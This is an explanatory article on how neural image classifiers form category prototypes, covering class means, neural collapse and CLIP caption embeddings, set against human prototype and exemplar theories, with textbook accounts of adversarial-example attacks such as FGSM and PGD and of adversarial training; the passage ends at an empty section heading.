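# How Learned Classifiers Form Category Prototypes, and How Adversarial Inputs Exploit Them

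## Categories, classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Its developers give it many labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers until its labels agree with theirs, without writing a definition of any category. Such programs do well on ordinary photographs, but a very small change to a photograph can make one fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what became the standard illustration. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added a faint pattern to it. GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two photographs look the same to a person. The pattern does not look like a gibbon either, and GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode",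 with 8.2% confidence. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a standard 8-bit image file could not store a change that small.

Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. It matters for security, but it also bears on an older question about categories. A person would probably mistake a panda for a gibbon only in bad light or at a distance, where the two animals look somewhat alike. But people can find no resemblance that explains GoogLeNet's mistake. This raises the question of what a classifier compares a photograph with, and whether people compare it with anything similar.

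### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a digital photograph as a list of numbers, x, which gives the brightness of each primary colour at each pixel. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the list has 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes x through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The second-to-last layer produces a list h(x), whose entries are called features. The space of all such lists is the feature space. Two photographs that are close together in this space receive similar scores, even if their pixels are very different.

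The last layer holds a weight vector wₖ and a single number bₖ, the bias, for each category k. From these it computes a raw score, or logit:

zₖ = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The category with the largest pₖ becomes the label, and that pₖ is the "confidence" in the panda example. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and a difference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 between two categories. For "gibbon" to reach 99.3%, its logit had to exceed the logit for "panda" by nearly 5 or more. "Panda" had been ahead before the change, so the faint pattern shifted the difference between the two logits by more than 5. The probabilities of the listed categories always add up to 100%, so a picture of something that is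 not on the list still gets a label.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log pᵧ, where pᵧ is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

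The trained network divides all possible inputs into decision regions, one for each label. The label changes at the decision boundary, the surface where the two highest logits are equal. In feature space, the boundary between two categories is flat because the difference between two linear scores is linear. In pixel space, the earlier layers give the boundary a complicated shape. The altered panda image lies just beyond such a boundary.

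### Three accounts of human categories

The oldest account of human categories is that each has a definition, a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for membership. A triangle, for instance, is a closed plane figure with three straight sides, and no triangle is more of a triangle than another. Everyday categories fit this account badly. Nobody has found conditions that pick out all games and only games. Eleanor Rosch's experiments of 1973 and 1975 also showed that people readily grade the members of a category, which a definition alone does not predict. They judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin.

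Michael Posner and Steven Keele (1968) made distorted versions of a few random dot patterns by moving the dots, then taught people to sort the distortions without showing them the originals. Afterwards people sorted the unseen originals about as reliably as the patterns they had practised on, as if they had averaged the distortions and stored the result. Reed (1972), in *Pattern recognition and categorization*, tested one probability model and three distance models on categories that people learned from examples rather than logical rules. In the models that succeeded, people formed a prototype of each category and compared a new pattern's distance to each prototype, giving most weight to the features that best distinguished the categories.

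As a formula, the prototype mₖ is the average of the nₖ known members of category k, and the rule picks the nearest one:

mₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ xᵢ, summing over the members of k

label(x) = the k with the smallest d(x, mₖ), where d(x, m) = √( Σᵥ aᵥ (xᵥ − mᵥ)² )

Here v indexes the features, which for a drawn face might be the height of the forehead or the length of the nose, and aᵥ is the weight the person gives to feature v.

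Medin and Schaffer (1978) and Nosofsky (1986) did without the average. On their exemplar account people remember individual members, and a new item goes to the category whose remembered members it resembles most, taken together. In Nosofsky's version the probability of choosing category k is

P(k | x) = Σ sim(x, xᵢ) over the members of k, divided by Σ sim(x, xⱼ) over all remembered items

sim(x, xᵢ) = exp(−c · d(x, xᵢ))

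The constant c sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. Medin and Schaffer's earlier rule multiplied similarities across features. If d is the sum of the differences on each feature, the exponential of that sum is a product of one term per feature, so the later rule includes the earlier one as a special case.

The dot-pattern results fit both accounts, because an original lies close to all of its distortions and so has a high summed similarity even if nobody has stored an average. A category with two separate clusters is a better test. Suppose items differ only in length, category A has members of length 1, 2, 8 and 9, and category B has members of length 11, 12 and 13. The prototypes are 5 and 12. An item of length 9 is nearer to 12, so the prototype rule puts it in B, although it is identical to a known member of A. The exemplar rule, with c = 1, gives A a probability of about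 87%. An item of length 5 is the best possible member of A by the prototype rule, but its summed similarity to the members of A is about a tenth of that for an item of length 9.

Clusters of this kind turn up in real data. Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, trained a network on handwritten digits without labels, assuming that the digits group around learned prototypes. The digit 1 ended up in two nearby areas of the network's internal space. With 500 prototypes, the prototypes spread through both areas and none fell in the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues place prototype and exemplar models at opposite ends of a scale. A prototype model summarises a category by the parameters of a single distribution, an exemplar model keeps every point, and a model with several prototypes per category comes in between.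 They also report that exemplar models explain laboratory learning extremely well, but note that most of those experiments used simplified stimuli.

A classifier's last layer is closer in form to the prototype account, since it stores one weight vector for each category and no individual photographs. The resemblance can grow late in training, when the features of each class may cluster so tightly around their average that the network gives the same labels as a rule that picks the class with the nearest average. This pattern is called neural collapse.

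### What counts as an adversarial example

In the broad sense an adversarial example is any input that someone has designed to make a model fail. The narrower sense, which allows measurement, starts from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly as y. A perturbation δ makes an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Two common norms are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is ordinary straight-line distance.

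L∞ and L2 budgets permit quite different changes. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the customary budgets for small colour photographs of 3,072 values each: 8/255 in L∞ and 128/255 in L2, where the full brightness range is 1. The L∞ budget lets every value shift by up to about 3% of the range. If they all shift that far, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget lets one value move by half the range if the others don't change, which the L∞ budget forbids.

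The formula leaves out the condition that the altered picture must still show a panda. This can't be checked with a norm, and a small ε is only a proxy for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they concede that better notions of similarity still need research. How small ε must be also depends on the pictures. Goodfellow and his co-authors used an L∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and people can still read the result. A change of that size would be plainly visible in a photograph.

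An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, so that f(x + δ) = t. Neither kind involves tampering with the training data, which is a separate attack called data poisoning.

Random noise is much less effective than designed changes at fooling a classifier. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared the two on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full brightness range, left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Designed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

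### Finding the change

The study of deliberately manipulated inputs is older than deep learning, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) traces it to work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. For neural networks, Szegedy and colleagues framed the problem as finding the smallest change δ that makes a classifier f give an input x a chosen label t. This means minimising the L2 norm of δ, subject to f(x + δ) = t and every pixel value staying in its valid range. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they used an approximate optimisation method to make AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label a series of correctly recognised photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

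That search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ denotes the network's weights, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss, the attack keeps them fixed and changes the input to raise it. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so under a linear approximation of the loss, the best strategy is to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version, in which the attacker replaces y with the wanted label t and subtracts the step to lower the loss for t.

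With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images after the single step, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The step is exactly the worst change within the budget for a purely linear classifier, but it is an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x and its direction may be wrong slightly farther away.

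The remedy is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₛ₊₁ = Π( xₛ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₛ, y)) )

The attack begins at x₀ = x, or at a random point within the budget, and α is the step size. The projection, Π, moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. For images, attackers also clip each value to the valid brightness range. Su and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Without the projection, ten such steps could change a value by 20/255, which would exceed the budget. They report that PGD, targeted or untargeted, can reduce a normally trained network's accuracy to 0%.

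PGD does not guarantee that it has found the worst change, because the loss has many local peaks and a gradient method may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs reached many different peaks of about the same height, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment supports that conjecture but, as they acknowledge, does not exclude an isolated higher peak, so a network that withstands PGD may still have adversarial examples within the budget.

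### Adversarial training

If gradients can find harmful changes, a developer can train on them. Adversarial training replaces the usual goal, a low average loss on the training data, with a low average loss on the worst allowed version of each item:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe the procedure. The trainer draws a batch of labelled examples, attacks each one using the network's current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked versions with their correct labels. The attack has to be rerun for every batch because the changes that fool the network depend on its weights. Danskin's theorem justifies the update when the attack finds the exact worst-case change and the loss has a suitable shape. Deep networks do not meet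 these conditions, but the method still works well in practice.

An early version, in the 2014 paper, gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on single-step adversarial ones. On MNIST it cut the error rate under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation, not from variety in the data. The fix was partial, since the new network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it was wrong. The single-step attack is also a weak one to train against, and the lecture notes advise against using it for either attack or defence.

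Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead and found that this required considerably larger networks than ordinary accuracy does. In 2017 their best models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks they tried. They argued that a low worst-case loss is a guarantee because it covers every change within the budget. This holds for the true maximum loss, but training and testing with PGD only estimate that maximum from below, for one norm and one budget at a time.

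## What a category prototype is inside a classifier

Researchers use the word "prototype" for four different things in a classifier, and what is true of one is often false of another. One is the class mean, μₖ, which is the average feature vector of a category's training examples. It has the same form as the prototype in Reed's model of human categorization, but uses learned features instead of visible ones. An ordinary network doesn't compute or store class means, so researchers calculate them afterwards by passing the training images through the network.

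The weight vector wₖ is part of the network, and the last layer uses it to score every input for category k. A category's preferred input is the image that gives the category its highest score. To find one, a researcher runs the same kind of gradient search as in a targeted attack, but starts from a blank or random image and sets no perturbation budget. Some classifiers store one or more vectors for each category and label an input by comparing it with them. Learning vector quantization trains these vectors directly, prototypical networks compute them from a few labelled examples, and ProtoPNet ties each one to a patch of a training image.

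### When the highest score means the nearest mean

The last layer computes weighted sums, not distances, but with the right weights the two give the same label. The squared distance from a feature vector h to a class mean expands to

‖h − μₖ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 μₖ · h + ‖μₖ‖²

In the squared distance ‖h − μₖ‖², the term ‖h‖² is the same for every category, so it doesn't affect which mean is nearest. Dropping it and dividing by −2 leaves μₖ · h − ‖μₖ‖²/2, which is largest for the nearest mean. A last layer with wₖ = μₖ and bₖ = −‖μₖ‖²/2 therefore always gives the highest score to the category with the nearest mean. The bias is needed because a longer mean can have a larger product with h even when it is farther away. If two means are at (1, 0) and (3, 0), an input at (1, 0) has a product of 1 with its own mean and 3 with the other. Adding the biases of −0.5 and −4.5 gives scores of 0.5 and −1.5,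 so the input is assigned to its own category.

Training may not produce those weights. Suppose the dogs in a training set have average features (1, 1) and the cats (−1, −1). Within each category, the features are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The second feature is poor evidence, so the best linear rule divides each feature's contribution by its variance. The resulting weight vectors are (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), about 44 degrees away from the means. An animal at (−0.5, 3) is 2.5 units from the dog mean and 4.0 from the cat mean, but if dogs and cats are equally common, the rule gives it a 72% probability of being a cat.

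A weight vector also can't be interpreted on its own. Adding the same vector to every wₖ shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Two networks can therefore assign the same probabilities to every input even though their "dog" weight vectors point in different directions.

### High confidence far from the mean

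Even when the weight vectors equal the class means, a high score does not show that an input is close to the prototype. Suppose the dog mean is at (1, 0) and the cat mean at (−1, 0), the two animals are equally common, and both features vary around each mean with a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of "dog" against "cat":

log [ P(dog | h) / P(cat | h) ] = ½ ( ‖h − μ_cat‖² − ‖h − μ_dog‖² ) = 2x

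Here x is the first feature. The second feature cancels out because the two means do not differ on it.

| Features | Distance from dog mean | Distance from cat mean | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.881 |
| (4, 0) | 3 | 5 | 0.9997 |
| (1, 50) | 50 | 50.04 | 0.881 |

An input exactly at the dog mean gets a dog probability of 0.881, while one three units away at (4, 0) gets 0.9997, although only about one dog in 90 lies that far out. The probability is higher at (4, 0) because a cat there would be far rarer still, so the animal is almost certainly a dog, if it is one of the two. The score rises with distance from the rival category along the feature that separates the two, and it does not depend on other features. An input at (1, 50) therefore gets the same probability as one at the dog mean, even though it resembles nothing in either category.

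A classifier's preferred input for a category is not an average member of that category, because the search for it only maximises a score. In feature space, a linear score has no maximum, since it keeps rising as the feature vector grows in the direction of the category's weights. In pixel space, the valid brightness range limits the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who generated preferred inputs for a photograph classifier in 2013, penalised large pixel values. They also maximised the logit instead of the softmax probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other categories.

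### Neural collapse

In one widely studied setting, training drives the class means and weight vectors together. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks from three families of image classifier on seven standard image collections. They kept training for 300 or 350 passes through the data, long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The cross-entropy loss still falls in this phase because the probability of the correct label can always move closer to 1.

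The researchers found that the last layer and its features settle into a simple pattern, which they named neural collapse. Let K be the number of categories, μ_G the average of all training features, μₖ the average of those in category k, and uₖ = (μₖ − μ_G)/‖μₖ − μ_G‖ the direction from μ_G to μₖ. The pattern has four parts, labeled NC1 to NC4 in the literature.

NC1: the features of each category shrink to a single point.

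h(xᵢ) → μₖ for every training example xᵢ of category k

NC2: the class means become equally far from the overall average and equally spaced around it.

‖μₖ − μ_G‖ − ‖μⱼ − μ_G‖ → 0 and uₖ · uⱼ → −1/(K − 1) for every pair k ≠ j

NC3: each weight vector lines up with its centred class mean.

wₖ/‖wₖ‖ → uₖ

NC4: the network's label becomes the label of the nearest class mean.

the k with the largest wₖ · h + bₖ → the k with the smallest ‖h − μₖ‖

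The number −1/(K − 1) is the cosine of the angle between any two centred means, and it follows from the symmetry. If the categories are equally large, the centred means sum to zero. If the means also have equal lengths, their unit vectors uₖ sum to zero. The squared length of that sum is K + K(K − 1)c, where c is the common cosine, and setting it to zero gives c = −1/(K − 1). A squared length cannot be negative, so no equally spaced arrangement has a lower cosine, and the means are as far apart as they can be. Two means point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle, and ten have a cosine of −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.

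Papyan and his co-authors also proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer is the best one for its features. One version of the proof uses a result that Webb and Lowe published in 1990. They showed that, for a squared-error loss, the best weight vectors are the centred class means, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. In the example with a noisy second feature, that adjustment turned the weight vectors away from the means. In a collapsed network, the only variation left is between the class means, which are equally spaced, so the adjustment only rescales the weight vectors.

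The researchers checked NC4 on test images, which the networks had not seen in training. The share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed fell towards zero as training continued. Training the networks further after they reached zero training error also raised test accuracy in most cases, by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks.

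The class means in a fully collapsed network are equally spaced, so the distances between them don't give a taxonomy of the classes. The mean for "cat" is as far from the mean for "dog" as it is from the mean for "truck".

### Why training produces the pattern

The usual explanation simplifies the network drastically. The unconstrained-features model ignores the pixels and every layer except the last, and treats the feature vector of each training image as a quantity that training can set freely. The reasoning is that a large network can produce almost any features it needs. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study the following problem:

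minimise over W, H and b: average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

W contains the weight vectors, H contains the feature vectors of all training images, and b contains the biases. The λ terms penalise large values, as weight decay does in practice.

NC1 follows from comparing the features of all the dog photographs with their average, holding the weights fixed. Cross-entropy is convex in the features, so the loss at the average is never higher than the average of the individual losses. The penalty on squared length is strictly lower at the average whenever the features differ. Replacing differing features with the dog mean therefore lowers the total, so no spread is left at the minimum. The spacing between categories follows from the network lowering its loss by widening the gap between the correct logit and the others. With limited lengths and equally large categories,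 the simplex is the best way to do this for all categories at once.

Zhu and colleagues prove that simplex solutions are the only global minima if the categories are equally large and the feature space has at least as many dimensions as categories. If it has more dimensions than categories, every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, where some direction leads further down, so gradient descent does not get stuck. They also explain that the bias cancels the contribution of the overall average μ_G to the logits, since μ_G cannot be zero in the many networks that set negative features to zero.

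Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, reach the same result with fixed caps on the lengths in place of penalties. Collapse does not appear in their model if the cap measures the features' length with a norm other than the ordinary one. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) gives a second explanation, linking collapse to gradient descent's tendency to produce large margins, the gaps between the correct logit and its rivals. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the training algorithm matters. Zhu and colleagues obtained collapse with three different algorithms and put more weight on the loss and the size of the network, whereas *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that the algorithm is important.

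The main weakness of these models is that they leave out the images. *CÆNL* (2026) reviews attempts to make them more like real networks. In some deeper versions of the model, training tends to reach solutions with fewer dimensions than full collapse. For certain ResNets and transformers, two common network designs, theorists have proved that the best possible solution is approximately collapsed, and the approximation improves with depth.

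### Where the collapse is incomplete

Real networks do not fully reach the ideal pattern, even on their training images. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, note that the measured spread within categories usually levels off above zero. The last layers cannot freely rearrange the features they receive, which may be far from collapsed. Tirer and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps the final features close to those of an earlier layer, and they prove that the spread within categories, relative to the spread between class means, shrinks from the earlier layer to the later one. In a preliminary experiment with a small network and 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, likewise found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and furthest,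 and the first hidden layer least. A class mean taken from an early layer therefore summarises points that are much more spread out.

Features cluster less tightly on test images than on training images. Hui and colleagues trained several kinds of network on five image collections and compared the spread within categories to the spread between class means. The ratio fell close to zero on the training images in many settings, but it never became negligible on the test images. They had reason to expect this, because if test images always landed exactly on the correct mean, whatever the size of the training set, a network trained on ten pictures would already contain the best possible classifier. A weaker requirement is that each test image land on some class mean, right or wrong. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not meet this requirement either, and Hui and colleagues report that results for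 the two requirements were generally similar. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that a network could meet the weaker requirement and still misclassify every test image.

This is consistent with Papyan and colleagues' finding that networks label test images by the nearest mean. The network and the nearest-mean rule can give an image the same label even when its features are far from every mean, as long as the correct mean is the nearest. The labels then fit the prototype account, although the individual images do not closely resemble the prototype.

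Categories of unequal size break the symmetry. Fang and colleagues analysed datasets with a few large categories and a few small ones. As the imbalance grows, the weight vectors of the small categories move closer together, and beyond a certain ratio they merge into a single vector. The small categories then no longer have separate prototypes in the weight-vector sense, and the network gives them equal probabilities for any given input. Fang and colleagues derived this from their simplified model, then observed it in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

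A classifier's features can also preserve subgroups within a category. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a network on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five clusters. But each cluster still contained two smaller ones matching the original categories, even after 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers used a clustering method to reconstruct ten labels from the features, then trained a linear classifier on those labels. It scored more than 93% on the original ten-way test, about as well as a network trained on all ten original labels.

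The mean of "airplane or dog" lies midway between the two smaller clusters, just as the mean length of 5 fell between the two groups in the earlier example. This doesn't make the labels less accurate, because the smaller clusters are much closer to each other than to the other class means. But the network loses some useful detail. Hui and colleagues first trained networks on two broad categories, such as odd and even digits, and then retrained them on the individual classes within them. The more a network had collapsed in the first stage, the worse it performed in the second.

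Some networks never meet the conditions for collapse. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), these conditions include that near-identical inputs have the same label and that training continues past zero error. A language model that predicts the next word meets neither, because the same opening words can continue in many ways and no amount of training removes all the errors. Hui and colleagues also point out that developers often train models on internet-scale data for less than one full pass, and that such models can perform well without fitting their training data closely enough to collapse.

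### Captions as prototypes

The vector that stands for a category need not come from pictures. CLIP, a system that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network that produce vectors in the same space. The developers trained the two on 400 million images with captions, so that the vector of an image would be more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. To make a classifier, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text network turns it into a vector tₖ, called its embedding. The image network turns a picture into a vector v. The system scales all these vectors to length 1 and computes

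zₖ = s (tₖ · v)

where s is a constant that training has set. Because all the vectors have length 1, ‖v − tₖ‖² = 2 − 2 tₖ · v, so the highest score always goes to the nearest caption. The biases in the nearest-mean rule would be the same for every category, and CLIP can do without them.

A caption embedding therefore serves as a prototype, although it is not the average of any images. Radford and colleagues got better results on ImageNet by averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded captions for each category. Liang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so the embedding of "a photo of a dog" is some distance from the embeddings of all photographs of dogs. The classifier still works because it picks the nearest caption, however far away that caption is, as in the two-mean example. *Understanding Prompt Tuning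 for V-L Models Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) proposes adjusting the prompts so that text and image vectors follow the same simplex, which would bring such systems closer to the collapsed pattern.

### Whether classifiers have prototypes or only averages

Any set of vectors has an average, so we can't learn how a classifier works just from the fact that its classes have means. The average may not even match a possible input. Suppose two features record the direction an object faces as a point on a circle, (cos a, sin a). If a category's photographs show the object evenly from all sides, the class mean is (0, 0), the center of the circle. Every photograph produces a point on the circle itself, so none has the features of this "prototype".

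Some of the evidence on neural collapse strengthens the objection. Zhu and colleagues report that collapse still occurs when they train large networks on random labels. Each class mean then summarises an arbitrary set of images, which has no typical member. They also found that fixing the weight vectors as a simplex before training reduced one network's memory use by over 20% without loss of accuracy, and *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) asks in its subtitle whether a network needs a learned last layer at all. With fixed weights, the direction that represents "dog" is set before training, which then moves the features of dog images towards it. The position of a prototype therefore need not reflect anything that the members of the category have in common.

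In a collapsed network, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean gives almost the same labels as the network itself, even on new images. An average that only described the features could easily give different labels, as it did in the example with a noisy second feature. The weight vectors are also scaled copies of the centred means, so the last layer scores an input by comparing it with them. A mean can be useful for sorting images even if no image matches it exactly. Similarly, we can ask which country's average a family is closer to, even though the average family has a fractional number of children.

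This reply applies only to the last layer, and only to networks whose training produces the pattern. Hui and colleagues note that two networks can have identical decision boundaries even though only one of them has collapsed, so we can't tell from labels alone that a network compares inputs with class means. A close match also doesn't show that an input belongs to the category, since Su and colleagues found that targeted attacks move an image's features almost exactly onto the mean of the wrong class. The objection is weakest against classifiers with stored vectors, which are designed to compare inputs with those vectors and in some cases tie each vector to part of a real training image.

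## Typicality: whether classifiers grade members as people do

A classifier that compares inputs with an average member of each category can grade members by how close they are to that average. People also grade members by typicality, which is how good an example of its category they judge a member to be. Iordan (2016) notes that people recognise typical members faster and make fewer mistakes when confirming their category. People also recall typical members more often and extend new information about them more readily to the whole category, according to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018).

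A penguin is certainly a bird but an atypical one, so typicality differs from the probability of belonging to a category. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman, 2016) relates typicality to P(x | k), the probability that a member of category k has the features x. A classifier instead estimates P(k | x), the probability that an item with features x is a member of k. If one bird photograph in 1,000 shows a penguin, and nothing except a penguin looks like one, then P(penguin features | bird) is 0.001 and P(bird | penguin features) is 1.

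Typicality also differs from frequency and image quality. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird, but most people don't consider them good examples of birds. A network might give a low score both to a blurred photograph of a robin, a typical bird, and to a sharp photograph of a penguin, an atypical one, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the animal is unusual or the picture is bad.

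### Measuring typicality in a network

Researchers have used the category's logit, its softmax probability and the distance from an image's features to the class mean to measure how typical an image is of a category. These measures can rank the same images differently. ImageNet, the collection of more than a million photographs used to train most of the networks in these studies, has separate categories called "bathtub" and "tub, vat". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that a bathtub belongs in both. Suppose an ordinary bathtub gets a logit of 12 for each of the two categories, while a strange bathtub gets 9 for "bathtub" and 4 for "tub, vat", and both get very low logits for all other categories. Softmax gives "bathtub" a probability of only 50% for the ordinary bathtub and 99.3% for the strange one, so the strange bathtub ranks as more typical by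 probability even though its logit is lower.

The distance to the class mean can disagree with both, as in the earlier two-mean example, where the score kept rising as an input moved away from its own mean. The choice of distance also matters. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so an image whose features are twice the class mean is at cosine distance zero from it, but its straight-line distance equals the mean's length. If neural collapse puts the features of all a category's training images at their mean, distance can't separate the typical ones from the atypical ones, and the measure only works on new images.

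Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, object that an ordinary class mean counts good and bad examples equally, and that ordinary distance treats every feature as equally important. They average only the typical members and use a weighted distance:

δ(x, k) = Σᵥ |ωₖᵥ| · |hᵥ(x) − μₖᵥ|

Here μₖᵥ is the typical members' average on feature v, and ωₖᵥ is the relevance of that feature to category k. The method requires choosing the typical members in advance. *Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory* (2019), which builds prototypes in the same way, treated images as typical if a classifier assigned them to the category with a score above 0.99. This is partly circular, since the classifier's score is one of the measures of typicality that need checking against people's judgements. The criterion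 can also count adversarial images as typical, such as the altered panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

### Predicting people's ratings

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) compared network scores with human ratings. They chose eight ImageNet categories: banana, bathtub, coffee mug, envelope, pillow, soap dispenser, table lamp and teapot. They found 16 new photographs for each category, since a network might score a photograph highly just because it had been trained on it. The photographs varied widely, but each showed a single large object from a standard view with nothing in front of it. Thirty people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each photograph fit their idea of the category.

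The researchers tested OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, all convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. All three had learned only to predict ImageNet labels. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When they split the raters into two halves, the average correlation between the halves was 0.92, roughly the best any model could achieve.

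| Network | Logit | Softmax probability | Cosine distance to class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverFeat | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AlexNet | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.69 | 0.63 | not tested |

All three measures predicted the ratings about equally well, although they can disagree on individual images. An older system with simpler, hand-designed features reached only 0.28. Lake and his co-authors also computed class means at each layer of OverFeat and AlexNet, and found that agreement with people rose steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Whether averaging a large set of photographs produces human-like grades therefore depends heavily on the features used.

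It was not obvious that classifiers trained to predict labels would grade typicality as people do. In laboratory studies, people who learn to predict labels are less likely to form prototypes than people who learn to predict missing features. Lake and colleagues suggest that the number of categories may explain why the classifiers' results differ from those studies. Most of the studies used two categories, which a single rule can distinguish. With 1,000 categories there are 499,500 pairs, and it may be easier to learn 1,000 prototypes than a rule for every pair.

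The correlations varied widely between categories. For teapots, the softmax correlations were 0.38, 0.21 and 0.07. These figures are also imprecise, since with 16 photographs a measured correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.88. GoogLeNet named objects more accurately than the other two networks but predicted typicality no better. Some disagreements arose because the networks misidentified the object, taking a red bathtub for a dining table and a blue coffee mug for a bucket.

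*What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) looked for the most and least typical examples of everyday categories in 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and the newer vision transformers. It found that the networks agree with one another to a significant degree and largely match human judgements of typicality, so the result does not depend on one network design. The grades may still reflect biases in the photographs rather than the categories themselves, because all 42 networks learned from the same collection.

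### Errors on atypical images

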